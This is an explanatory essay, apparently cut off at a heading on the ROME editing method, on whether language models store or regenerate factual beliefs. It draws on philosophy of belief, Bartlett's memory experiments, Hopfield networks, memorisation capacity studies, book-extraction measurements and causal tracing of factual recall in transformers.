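# Whether AI systems retrieve or regenerate their beliefs, and what follows for knowledge editing

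## What it means for a model to store a belief

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting the numbers inside the network until its predictions fit that writing. A network that predicts well can also answer factual questions. Any current model will answer "Paris" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, but the answer doesn't show how the model arrived at it. That process matters for knowledge editing, the practice of changing a model's beliefs about one chosen matter while leaving the rest alone. It also matters for auditing a model, which means finding out what its beliefs are.

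### Three ways to arrive at "Paris"

The simplest possibility is copying, in which the system stores an item separately and returns it unchanged. A text file with the line "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" works like this. A language model does something similar when the line appears in the user's message or in a web page that a search tool has just fetched.

In lookup, the model returns an answer through an association it learned for that particular fact. For example, training on many sentences about the Eiffel Tower has tuned the network so that the name, together with a question about place, brings up "Paris". The weights that carry this association may also carry many others, so the fact may have no separate entry in the network. This still counts as lookup because the model couldn't answer without the association it learned for this fact.

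A model regenerates a belief when it computes the answer from the question and from structure it uses for many facts, without having learned an association for that answer. For example, a network that had learned the positions of landmarks and cities, much as on a map, could work out that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris even if no training text mentioned the two together. It could use the same positions to tell whether the tower is north of Lyon. Psychologists call this kind of process reconstruction.

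The useful distinction between retrieving and regenerating an answer is whether training put something in place for that particular fact. In a loose sense, a network regenerates all its answers because it computes every output afresh, but that sense doesn't distinguish one kind of answer from another. Even the useful distinction is a bit blurry. The map-like network must have learned where the tower is, which is already something about the tower, and only the step from position to city is new.

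The obvious way for an outsider to tell retrieval from regeneration is to check how exactly a system reproduces a text. A file returns misprints and random digits as accurately as ordinary text, whereas a system that rebuilds its answers from general structure will tend to smooth out oddities. Inexact reproduction is therefore good evidence against copying, but exact reproduction is much weaker evidence for it, because training can fit a network so closely to a text that it reproduces every word without a separate copy anywhere.

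A model's errors often reveal more about how it stores beliefs than its correct answers do. If each record is stored separately, the model should fail by returning nothing or by returning the wrong record whole. It can mix details when items share the same weights, for instance by giving the architect of one tower with the opening date of another. Such blends are evidence against copying, but they do not settle whether the model looks beliefs up or regenerates them, because stored associations that share weights can also interfere with each other.

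A better test of whether a system retrieves or computes an answer is a question that never occurred in training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives 245 + 382 = 627 as one of the indefinitely many things a person could come to believe. Neither a stored record nor a learned association helps with a sum the system has never met, so a system that reliably gets such sums right must be computing them. But training sets are so large that a researcher who thinks a question is new may have missed a page containing the answer. One way to avoid this problem is to ask about invented people and places.

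Finally, one can change an item and see what else changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a mountain to contrast maps with lists of sentences. Moving the mountain north on a map also changes its distance from the coast and the direction of the hike to the oasis. In a list, replacing "15 km north of the river" with "20 km north of the river" leaves every other sentence unchanged until somebody works out the consequences. The entry is about human minds, and maps make it easy to understand how people update many beliefs at once, while lists make it easy to understand how they end up contradicting themselves. In a neural network, unlike in a map or a list, answers with no logical connection to the mountain may also change, just because they depend on the same numbers.

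### The parts of a transformer

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a design built from a stack of similar layers. The model first splits the text into a sequence of tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one such as "Eiffel" may be several. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then updates the vectors and passes them to the next.

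A model's weights are numbers set during training that stay fixed whatever question the model is answering. Together they form the model's store. Activations, which include the vectors, are numbers the network computes for each particular text. If the prompt doesn't mention Paris, whatever connects the Eiffel Tower to Paris has to come from the weights, and any processing of the question happens in the activations.

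Every layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between tokens: at each position the model scores the earlier positions for relevance and takes in a weighted mix of what they hold. This is how the vector at the end of the question can come to contain the fact that the question is about the Eiffel Tower. The feed-forward block, usually called the MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), works on each position by itself. In its basic form it takes the vector *x* at that position and computes

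MLP(*x*) = W₂ · f(W₁ · *x*)

where W₁ and W₂ are large tables of weights and f is a simple function that, roughly speaking, lets high values through and suppresses low ones. One can read each row of W₁ as a pattern to look for in *x*, and the matching column of W₂ as what to add when the pattern is there. On that reading the block looks rather like a table of associations, which makes it a natural place to search for facts. It is not a table with one fact per row, though. Many rows respond to a single input, and a single row responds to many inputs.

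Attention and the MLP block both add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, so information from an early layer can still be available many layers later. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, say "Paris", appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text to get the next. If the model writes out an intermediate step before its final answer, it can therefore use that step. Developers call such preliminary text "thinking", and it can change which facts the model is able to bring up.

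### Why researchers speak of belief

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case, whether or not the person is thinking about it at the moment. They disagree about what having a belief consists in. Representationalists hold that believing something means having a representation of it in the mind, ready for use in inference and action. Dispositionalists hold that belief depends on what a being is disposed to do, and they regard its inner workings as incidental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their view with Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction who comes to Earth and becomes a tax lawyer. It seems natural to say he believes that American tax returns are normally due on April 15, whatever is inside his head.

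In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) gave a modest reason for using the word "belief", which they borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett had observed that one can replace "belief" with a technical term when describing a raccoon and still predict the animal by the same logic. They preferred "belief" to "knowledge" because, although a model may contain knowledge for its users, saying that the model itself knows something is a stronger claim. On the traditional account, knowledge has to be true and justified.

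Hase and colleagues then turned the idea into tests. A model that believes "A viper is a vertebrate" should also accept the paraphrase "Vipers are vertebrates" and the entailed claim that a viper has a brain. If someone changes the model's answer about whether vipers are vertebrates, its answers about whether vipers are venomous and whether Chile is a country should stay the same. In models of about 100 million weights, consistency under paraphrase was below 70 percent and consistency under entailment was mixed, so the researchers concluded that the models had only limited belief-like qualities. Those models are tiny by present standards and their scores are out of date, but the same tests can be used on a model of any size.

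As a working definition, a model's belief is a claim that the model treats as true across differently worded questions and in its reasoning. The word "belief" here implies nothing about experience. This definition is closer to the dispositional view, as a study of storage requires, because defining beliefs as stored representations would settle in advance whether models store them. Under the working definition, a belief may have its own entry in the store (a core belief), or the model may affirm it only because it follows from other things the model holds true (a derived belief).

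A serious objection is that storing information is not the same as believing it. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out that people learn about the world from dictionaries, and about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, though neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. They also raise a deeper objection, which applies even if a model's internal states represent the world. A false belief is defective, but someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake. If a model is trained only to predict text, its internal states serve their purpose when they help with prediction, and a false representation of the world could help as much as a true one. On this argument, such states are not beliefs, because truth is not the standard for them.

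Hofweber and colleagues do not extend this conclusion to every model. After the text-prediction stage, developers usually train a model further, often on ratings from people. If the raters reward truthful answers, truth can become part of what the model's internal states are for. Camera input or training text selected for being true might have the same effect. The researchers acknowledge that ratings are imperfect for this purpose, because raters reward what they believe is true and can be wrong.

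The dictionary half of the objection seems more important for editing. A dictionary cannot reason from its entry on Paris to the conclusion that a visitor to the tower should bring euros. The working definition requires the claim to turn up in the model's reasoning in order to exclude such cases. The half about truth concerns the purpose of the internal states, and whether an edit to the weights works does not depend on how philosophers settle that question.

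The same researchers also offer a way to put a number on how strongly a model believes a claim *p*. Ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities it gives to every way of agreeing, which yields as(*p*). Do likewise for every way of disagreeing, which yields ds(*p*). The strength of belief is then

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

If a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to agreeing with a claim, 0.15 to disagreeing and 0.25 to evasive replies, its credence in the claim is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.8. Dividing by 0.75 excludes the evasive replies, which would otherwise make the belief look weaker than it is. Hofweber and colleagues say that the formula captures only revealed belief and fails for a model that can lie. The formula also relies on a single form of question, so a high credence does not by itself satisfy the working definition.

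### The same question about human memory

The question of whether a mind keeps its contents or rebuilds them is far older than neural networks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* traces the picture of memory as a storehouse from Plato, who compared the mind to a wax tablet that holds exact impressions, through Augustine to Locke and Hume. On this picture, stored items may decay or become hard to reach, but they otherwise stay unchanged. Hirst (2022), in *Breaking from the Past*, likens it to a hard drive, from which one can delete a memory or two without damaging the others.

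The psychologist Frederic Bartlett attacked this picture in his book *Remembering* (1932). His best-known experiment used "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale he chose because its logic would seem strange to English readers. According to Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, participants in Cambridge read the story twice at normal speed, wrote it down from memory about 15 minutes later, and did so again at longer and longer intervals, in one case after ten years. Bartlett went through each person's versions in order, noting what was missing, changed or new.

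Participants forgot much of the story, as we would expect if memory were a storehouse. But they also replaced unfamiliar details with familiar ones, so seal hunting became fishing and canoes became boats. In the original, something black comes out of the dying man's mouth, and at least one participant took this to be his soul. Hirst reports that many recalled the tale taking place on an island, although the text mentions no island. The loss of stored records can explain the omissions, but not an added detail such as the island.

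Bartlett also found blends. He showed people portraits of five military men and questioned them afterwards, and they moved pipes, moustaches and cap badges from one face to another. According to Wagoner, they added details that belonged to none of the five about twice as often as they moved details between faces. Some of Bartlett's questions suggested details that were not in the portraits, so his prompting partly accounts for these figures.

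Frederic Bartlett concluded that remembering is "an imaginative reconstruction", which people build from an organised mass of past experience (he called it a schema) and a few details that stand out. Hirst explains the idea with a tennis stroke. The stroke depends on years of practice, but players don't retrieve a stored stroke, because they would need a separate one for every possible ball.

Bartlett worked informally, and for decades nobody managed to replicate his experiment. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed his procedure closely, with tests after 15 minutes, one week and six months. They found the same rationalising and additions, and the share of distorted material grew with time. These results do not show that memory is always wrong. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, blame textbooks for that reading,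 and partly Bartlett himself, who overstated his case. He had recorded a woman who could still give two proper names from the story after ten years, and he granted that such recall looks very much like the revival of a trace. On his theory, material that fits a person's existing schemas should survive more or less unchanged, so a correct answer is not evidence against reconstruction in people or in models.

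Michaelian (2011), in *Generative memory*, draws the philosophical conclusion that memory produces content it never took in, both when a memory forms and when it is retrieved. When people take in a scene, they select some of it, keep the gist, add background knowledge and combine these into one trace. They often remember seeing more of the scene than they did, because they fill in its likely surroundings as the memory forms. At retrieval they add more, such as a judgement about whether the memory comes from experience or imagination. Michaelian holds that this is normal remembering, and that it is mostly reliable because the processes that add content are good at adding the right content.

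For Michaelian, however, a person remembers an event only if a trace of it has lasted from then until now and contributes to the memory, and if the memory does not go too far beyond the trace. Michaelian acknowledges that "too far" is vague. By the definitions above, this makes human remembering a mixture, because a trace of the particular event persists, as in lookup, and general knowledge supplies the rest. The traces are also distributed, and many of them overlap in the same tissue. Langland-Hassan's *Propping up the Causal Theory* reports the critics' point that several past experiences can shape a single trace, which makes it hard to match the trace to one experience. An engineer looking for one fact among shared weights has much the same problem.

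Hirst regards neural networks as Bartlett's theory made precise. A new experience adjusts weights across the network, and no single node stands for the memory of John breaking a window. This may be too hasty a claim about language models, since a fact can depend on some weights much more than on others, and only experiments on actual models can show how much more. The comparison is loose in other ways too. Bartlett studied memory for stories and faces that his participants had seen on a particular occasion, whereas a model's answer about the Eiffel Tower is more like a person's general knowledge. People also change their memories by using them, but answering a question leaves a model's weights unchanged. Bartlett noted in his chapter *Experiments on Remembering* (1932) that frequent retelling soon fixes the form of a story, while long gaps let it go on changing almost indefinitely.

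### What an editor can get wrong

An engineer who thinks of a model's beliefs as files on a hard drive might try to make it believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by changing one record, then stop once it answers the original question with "Rome". If the model instead uses lookup through shared weights, this check misses any damage to other facts, so the engineer should also ask about Big Ben and the Louvre. If the model regenerates some of its answers, the edit may change that one reply but not the structure the model uses to work out which country the tower is in or which river runs past it. Those answers will still be consistent with Paris, and the model may reason its way back to the old belief. An engineer who still has the hard drive in mind will probably respond by rewriting the same record more forcefully, which doesn't correct those answers and puts more of the neighbouring facts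 at risk. The most studied editing methods, known as locate-then-edit, identify the weights responsible for a fact and then rewrite them, so they depend on such weights existing.

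## Patterns and texts returned exactly without a separate copy

A memory can return an item exactly even when no weight is reserved for that item. A simple example is the Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. It is much simpler than a transformer, and a version with six units is small enough to work through by hand.

### A memory with six units

Each unit is either on (1) or off (−1), and a weight connects every pair of units. A pattern is a list of values, one for each unit. Ambrogioni (2023), in *In search of dispersed memories*, gives the simplest way to store patterns, which is Hebb's rule: for each pair of units, multiply their two values in every pattern and add up the products. The weight between units *j* and *k* is then

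Wⱼₖ = Σ yⱼ · yₖ

where the sum runs over the stored patterns *y*. No unit has a weight to itself. Take these two patterns:

A = (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1)

B = (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1)

Units 1 and 3 match in both patterns, so each pattern adds 1 and the weight between them is 2. Units 1 and 4 have opposite values in both, which makes their weight −2. Units 1 and 2 match in A but not in B, so the two contributions cancel. The full set of weights is:

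| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

During recall, each unit multiplies the other units' values by its weights to them, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total. Suppose the first unit of A has flipped, leaving (−1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1). Unit 1 receives

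2 · 1 + (−2) · (−1) + (−2) · (−1) = 6

which is positive, so it switches back to 1. The totals for the other five units are 2, 2, −2, −2 and −2. These have the same signs as the units' present values, so nothing else changes, and one update has restored A exactly.

Hopfield explained this using energy, defined as minus the sum of Wⱼₖ · xⱼ · xₖ over all pairs of units, where *x* is the current state. Updating one unit at a time never raises the energy. The damaged pattern has an energy of −2 and A has −14, so A lies at the bottom of a valley. The states that lead down to A form its basin of attraction. Some damage leaves the network on the border between two basins. Flipping unit 2 of A gives (1, −1, 1, −1, −1, −1), which is one unit away from both A and B. The network ends at A if unit 2 updates first and at B if unit 5 does.

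None of these weights belongs to only one pattern. Of the 15 pairs of units, eight have a weight of zero because the contributions from A and B cancelled out, and each pattern contributed exactly half of the weight in the other seven. This is still lookup, because the network can return A only if training stored it in the weights.

The negative of A, (−1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1), and the negative of B are also stable, although nobody stored them. The product of two values stays the same when both change sign, so training on the negative of A would have produced exactly the same weights. Someone who had only the weights could work out that the network has four stable patterns, but not which two it was trained on.

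Suppose an engineer wants to change B and leave A alone. The patterns differ only at units 2 and 5, but changing the weight between those units from −2 to 2 makes both A and B unstable, and new patterns replace them. To remove B and keep A, the engineer has to subtract B's contribution from all 15 weights, which requires knowing every value in B. The network then turns B into A in one update.

### What happens when the memory is too full

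Adding a third pattern leaves this small network unable to return any of the three. Let C = (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1) and add its products to the weights. If the network starts from A, unit 5 now receives a total of 1 and flips, which gives (1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1). If it starts from B, unit 2 flips, and if it starts from C, unit 3 flips, and both lead to the same state. That state is the majority vote of the three patterns and differs from each of them in one unit.

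Physicists call a stable state that matches no stored pattern a spurious state. This one is a blend, rather like the faces that Bartlett's participants put together from several portraits. Larger networks can store only modestly more patterns before such errors appear. For random patterns, Ambrogioni gives a capacity that grows as D / (4 log₂ D) for D units, or roughly 25 patterns for 1,000 units. The exact formula depends on how many wrong units one tolerates.

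A modern Hopfield network can hold far more patterns, up to 2^(D/2). Its energy depends on how well the current state matches each stored pattern, and an exponential function exaggerates the differences, so the other patterns barely interfere with the best match. But Ambrogioni points out that the network's weights are simply the values of the patterns, so it has to keep the patterns themselves. Its greater capacity therefore comes from something much closer to copying.

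### How image generators pass from old images to new ones

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, and sometimes other data, by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. To train it, developers add random noise to images and adjust the network until it can estimate the noise they added.

Ambrogioni analyzed the hypothetical case of a network that learns this task perfectly from a limited set of images. As the last of the noise disappears, the process descends an energy function of the same form as a modern Hopfield network's, with the training images as the stored patterns. A perfect learner could therefore return only images from its training set. It would not keep a separate list of them, because training stores them in the weights of an ordinary deep network.

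Real diffusion models produce new images, and the associative-memory account attributes this to overfilling. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) illustrates this with a toy diffusion model. With two training points, the valleys of the energy lie on those points, but with nine, valleys begin to appear where there is no training point. Pham's *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) extends the experiment to 1,000 points, all taken from a circle. There, one continuous low ring has replaced the separate valleys, and the model can return points on the circle that were not in its training data.

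*Memorization to Generalization* (2025) reports spurious states in diffusion models trained by standard methods, at the point where memorisation starts to give way. To detect them in collections of digits, clothing, small photographs and churches, Pham finds the nearest training image and the nearest other generated image for each generated image. An image close to a training image counts as memorised. An image that resembles no training image but has near-duplicates among the other generated images is spurious. An image far from both is new. As the training sets grew, the memorised share fell and the new share rose. Spurious images were most common in between, at about 4,900 training images for the churches. Wider networks needed more training images to go through this change, as expected if they are memories with more capacity.

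The account is still partly an analogy. *In search of dispersed memories* deals with an ideal learner, and *Memorization to Generalization* does not claim that spurious images mix particular training images the way the majority vote above mixes A, B and C. Pham also acknowledges that the models are small, and that spurious images mark the point where models start producing new images but have not been proven to cause the change.

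Pham then studied diffusion models that generate text. With enough training data, these models repaired damaged sentences from outside the training set as reliably as sentences from within it. Exact restoration of a damaged text is therefore weaker evidence that a model stored the text, since the text may not have been in its training data.

### A short trace and a network that fills in the rest

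Some recent models of human memory combine a Hopfield-like store with a generative network, so that each makes up for the other's limits. Spens and Burgess proposed one in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (2024). In their model, a modern Hopfield network stands for the hippocampus, a brain region important for remembering events, and stores each experience after a single exposure. It then replays its contents to train a generative network, which stands for the cortex and gradually learns what scenes usually look like. Once the generative network can predict most of a scene, the trace in the hippocampus only needs to hold a compact description and the details that the prediction gets wrong. This saves space for whatever is new or unusual, but it also shifts recalled memories towards what is typical.

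In *GENESIS*, D'Alessandro, D'Amato and colleagues (2026) joined the two parts more closely. In their model, the generative network compresses every experience before storage, without first needing replay, and rebuilds it at recall. The researchers used images of coloured handwritten digits. For a red 6, the model stores a code for "6", a code for "red" and a short vector for the peculiarities of that 6, and it files this record under an even more compressed key. At recall, a cue is matched to the closest key, and the generative network turns the record back into an image.

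D'Alessandro and colleagues then varied how much information the short vector could carry, from 8 nats (about 11.5 bits) down to none. At 8 nats, the model rebuilt each image almost perfectly, including the handwriting. With less capacity, it still got the digit and colour right but replaced the other details with typical ones, so different red 6s came out more and more alike, until each was close to a standard red 6.

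GENESIS therefore both copies and regenerates in a single act of recall. It returns the record unchanged from a separate entry and regenerates the strokes of the digit from structure shared by all the images. In 50 experiments, the researchers withheld every example of one combination, such as red 5s, and the same generative network still produced convincing red 5s by combining the codes for "5" and "red". These are all simulations, so they show that such a design can produce human-like errors, but not that the brain uses it.

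### Reciting the Pledge of Allegiance

The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz agrees that recall is generative but argues that it needs no stored trace. In *Memory Isn't Real*, he considers a language model that recites the Pledge of Allegiance, the 31-word oath to the American flag. Because the model produces the oath one token at a time, Barenholtz concludes that its weights contain no representation of the pledge as a whole and only make each word likely given the words before it. In his view, the same is true of people ("We don't recite; we generate"), so neither they nor the model retrieve anything.

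Barenholtz supports the claim about people with two observations. When a relative asked him about the death penalty, he gave a detailed, orderly answer even though he had not consciously thought much about the question, so he suspects that the opinion did not exist until he was asked. He also notes that people can picture their mother's smile and can just as easily picture her doing a cartwheel into a ball pit, which he takes to mean that both pictures are made on the spot. He has applied the same approach to grammar and consciousness in essays published since June 2025.

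Barenholtz is right that a language model needs no separate copy of the pledge, but a model must still store information to recite a text exactly, as a counting argument shows. Suppose a model is trained to answer the prompt "Recite the number" with a particular string of 100 random digits. There are 10¹⁰⁰ such strings. The prompt and the program that runs the model are the same whichever string the training used, so two models that reliably recite different strings must have different weights. The weights therefore need at least 10¹⁰⁰ possible settings, which means that they carry at least log₂ 10¹⁰⁰, or about 332, bits of information about the string. This is true even though the model produces the digits one at a time, because the earlier digits, which help it keep its place, came from the same weights.

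The pledge needs fewer bits because English is partly predictable. Suppose a model that knew English but had never seen the pledge gave each correct next word a probability of 1/16 on average. Each word would then take four bits to specify, and the whole text would take 124. General knowledge of English would supply the rest, much as the generative network in GENESIS supplies the strokes of a digit. For the model to reproduce the pledge exactly every time, its weights must contain those 124 bits in some form.

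So Barenholtz's claim is true of copying but not of storage in general. The six-unit network returns A exactly although no part of it is a copy of A, which shows that a network can store a pattern without keeping a copy. He comes close to granting this when he writes that the past is "diffused through the weights of the network". That describes lookup through shared weights, and his remaining disagreement with the storehouse picture is largely about the word "stored". Someone who wanted to remove the pledge from a model would still have something to remove, though perhaps not in one place.

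His argument from imagination doesn't rule out storage either. GENESIS recombines colours and shapes into digits it was never shown, but it also stores a record of every episode. The death-penalty example is stronger, because a person may have no stored opinion on a new question. It suggests that people work out some of their opinions when asked, but it is weak evidence about how they recall a text they have learned by heart.

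### How many bits a weight can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, turned the counting argument into a measurement. If a model gives a text the probability *p*, an efficient code based on that model needs −log₂ *p* bits for the text, so more probable texts have shorter codes. The researchers count as memorised only the bits the trained model saves compared with a reference model of the text's general source. The comparison matters because a model that is good at arithmetic may print all 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ without having stored them.

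To exclude general knowledge, Morris and colleagues trained models on random text. Each item consisted of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits, each item carried 704 bits, and no token helped to predict another. They trained transformers with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, or weights, on larger and larger sets of items. The models memorised small sets completely. Beyond a certain set size, the total amount memorised stopped rising, at roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 items.

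Most of a parameter's bits seem to hold no training data. Doubling weight precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These values are lower bounds, since a better training method might store more.

Other experiments give lower figures. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), models stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter in small transformers, without training them to maximize storage. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. An adapter on a 1.5-billion-parameter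 model reached 2 bits per adapter parameter, and its true capacity may be higher. Differences in material and training probably explain the spread more than conflicting findings about transformers do.

One recent result appears to contradict all of these. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained models on up to 49,920 random facts of the form "subject, relation, object" and looked for the smallest model that got every one right. The number of facts a model could hold grew exponentially with its width, the length of the vectors it works with. This doesn't get around the limit, because every new subject also needs its own vector in the model's vocabulary table, and at the largest size this table made up 99 percent of all parameters. Counting the whole model, Basareh and colleagues got between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter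 for all sets of 1,560 facts or more.

In one dataset from the same experiments, every relation worked both ways, so if *a* is a sibling of *b*, then *b* is a sibling of *a*. Once there were 360 facts or more, models needed less width for these facts than for the same number of unrelated ones, presumably because they stored some facts and derived the others from the rule. This happened only when the researchers tuned the training thoroughly. With the lighter tuning usual in earlier work, models needed the same width whether or not the facts had any structure.

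These capacities are tiny compared with the amount of text used to train large models. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about one two-thousandth of that. Text can't be compressed nearly that much, so the model cannot have stored most of its training text.

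When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real web text, models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, and only then began to improve on passages they had not seen. This sequence is much like the one in diffusion models. The researchers suggest that a model with no capacity left has to share information between passages, which produces general knowledge. The team had removed duplicates from the training text, and with large enough training sets the models were no more likely to complete a training passage exactly than a new one, so exact completion was no longer a sign that a passage had been stored.

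### Books inside open models

An average over deduplicated passages is a poor guide to how much of a famous book a large model has memorised, because the model may have met that book many times in whole or in part. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured memorisation book by book in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have trained on. The difference also matters in copyright cases, where authors describe language models as giant copying machines and companies say the weights contain only statistical correlations. One side could easily cite Morris and colleagues' averages, and the other the results for a single book.

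The researchers took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book. They gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1 percent. This threshold is stricter than it may sound, because the probabilities of the individual tokens multiply. A model that gave each of the 50 correct tokens a 90 percent chance would get the whole passage right only about 0.5 percent of the time.

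Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, was the main exception. The table shows the share of each book that lies in passages a model would continue word for word at least 1 percent or at least 50 percent of the time.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
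| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.08% |

Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter* and got it to write out almost the entire book, nearly word for word. The model had also memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, although it could reproduce only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from the whole collection.

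To check whether the models were simply good at guessing how a novel continues, the researchers tested books published in 2025, after the training data for Llama 3.1 ends. In one such novel, no passage had a probability close to the threshold, apart from the copyright notice and some well-known quotations. They also tested Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, with a book from the collection. It could continue only famous passages that appear all over the internet, such as verses from the King James Bible. So the high probabilities for *Harry Potter* do come from storage. By the counting argument, if a model without access to a text has practically no chance of producing it, a model that is likely to produce it must have a great deal of information about it in its weights.

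The results also show how this storage differs from a file. Models can continue more passages when given a longer opening, although they fail on some even after 800 tokens, so recall depends on the cue, somewhat as it does in a Hopfield network. The output can also vary between attempts. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* that an older Llama model continues word for word about one time in seven. Counting two slightly different versions that the model also produces raises the figure to more than one in three.

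Tests that count only exact matches therefore miss some of what a model has stored. Cooper and colleagues developed a search that adds up the probabilities of many near-exact versions of a passage without generating thousands of samples. With OLMo 2 32B, an open model, including these versions raised the share of Wikipedia passages that count as extractable from 1.42 to 2.57 percent.

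## One fact about one person: how it is recalled and how it is rewritten

A model can recite a novel just by continuing a text it has seen, but to give Angela Merkel's mother tongue, it has to get from a name to one short answer. People can also word the question in many ways. Researchers usually study this kind of recall with prompts that a model completes with one word, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They split the fact into a subject (Angela Merkel), a relation (mother tongue) and an object (German).

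### From the name to the answer

An ordinary transformer processes text from left to right, so the whole name is first available at its last token, where early attention layers combine "Angela" and "Merkel". MLP blocks then add attributes of Merkel, such as her country and profession, to the vector at that position. The last token of the prompt, "is", receives the information that the question is about a mother tongue. Attention at "is" then extracts the matching attribute from the vector at the end of the name, and the model outputs "German".

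Most of this account comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on about 1,200 facts each that the models got right. To trace how information reaches the last token, they blocked its attention to chosen words, a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect occurred at earlier layers, so the relation seems to reach the last token before the information about the subject does.

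Geva and colleagues then examined the vector at the end of the name. A model normally converts only its final vector into word probabilities, but they applied the same conversion to earlier vectors and read off the top words. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off ten early MLP blocks in a row cut this share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30 percent.

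When the vector at the end of the name was read as words, the correct answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention has to pick it out from many other attributes. For 68 percent of the facts, at least one attention layer in GPT-2 added a vector at the last token whose top-ranked word was the final answer. MLP blocks did the same for 31 percent. In some cases, an attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, held the link between name and answer in its own weights. So a model can store facts in attention heads as well as in MLP blocks. Reading vectors as words is an approximation, especially in early layers.

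None of this settles whether the model looks up "German" or regenerates it. A model that has learned that Merkel was chancellor of Germany could infer her likely mother tongue without having stored that fact separately. It can't infer an obscure chemist's birthday this way, so it needs to look that up to answer reliably.

### Finding the layers that matter

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had earlier used a method called causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. They ran a prompt normally and recorded all the vectors. They then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's token vectors, which usually stopped the model from giving the correct answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but replaced selected vectors with those from the normal run. If replacing a vector restored the answer, that vector carried information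 the answer depended on.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers at the last token of the subject recovered 6.6 percentage points for the best group of layers. Restoring attention outputs at that token recovered only 1.6 points. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the end of the subject's name. There were exceptions, such as Windows Media Player, where the model relied on "Windows" rather than "Player" to name the maker.

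The roles of MLP blocks and attention may differ in other models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the importance of early MLP blocks in GPT-type models, but finds factual associations more concentrated in attention in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. This matters because the best-known editing methods change only MLP weights.

### Rewriting a fact with ROME

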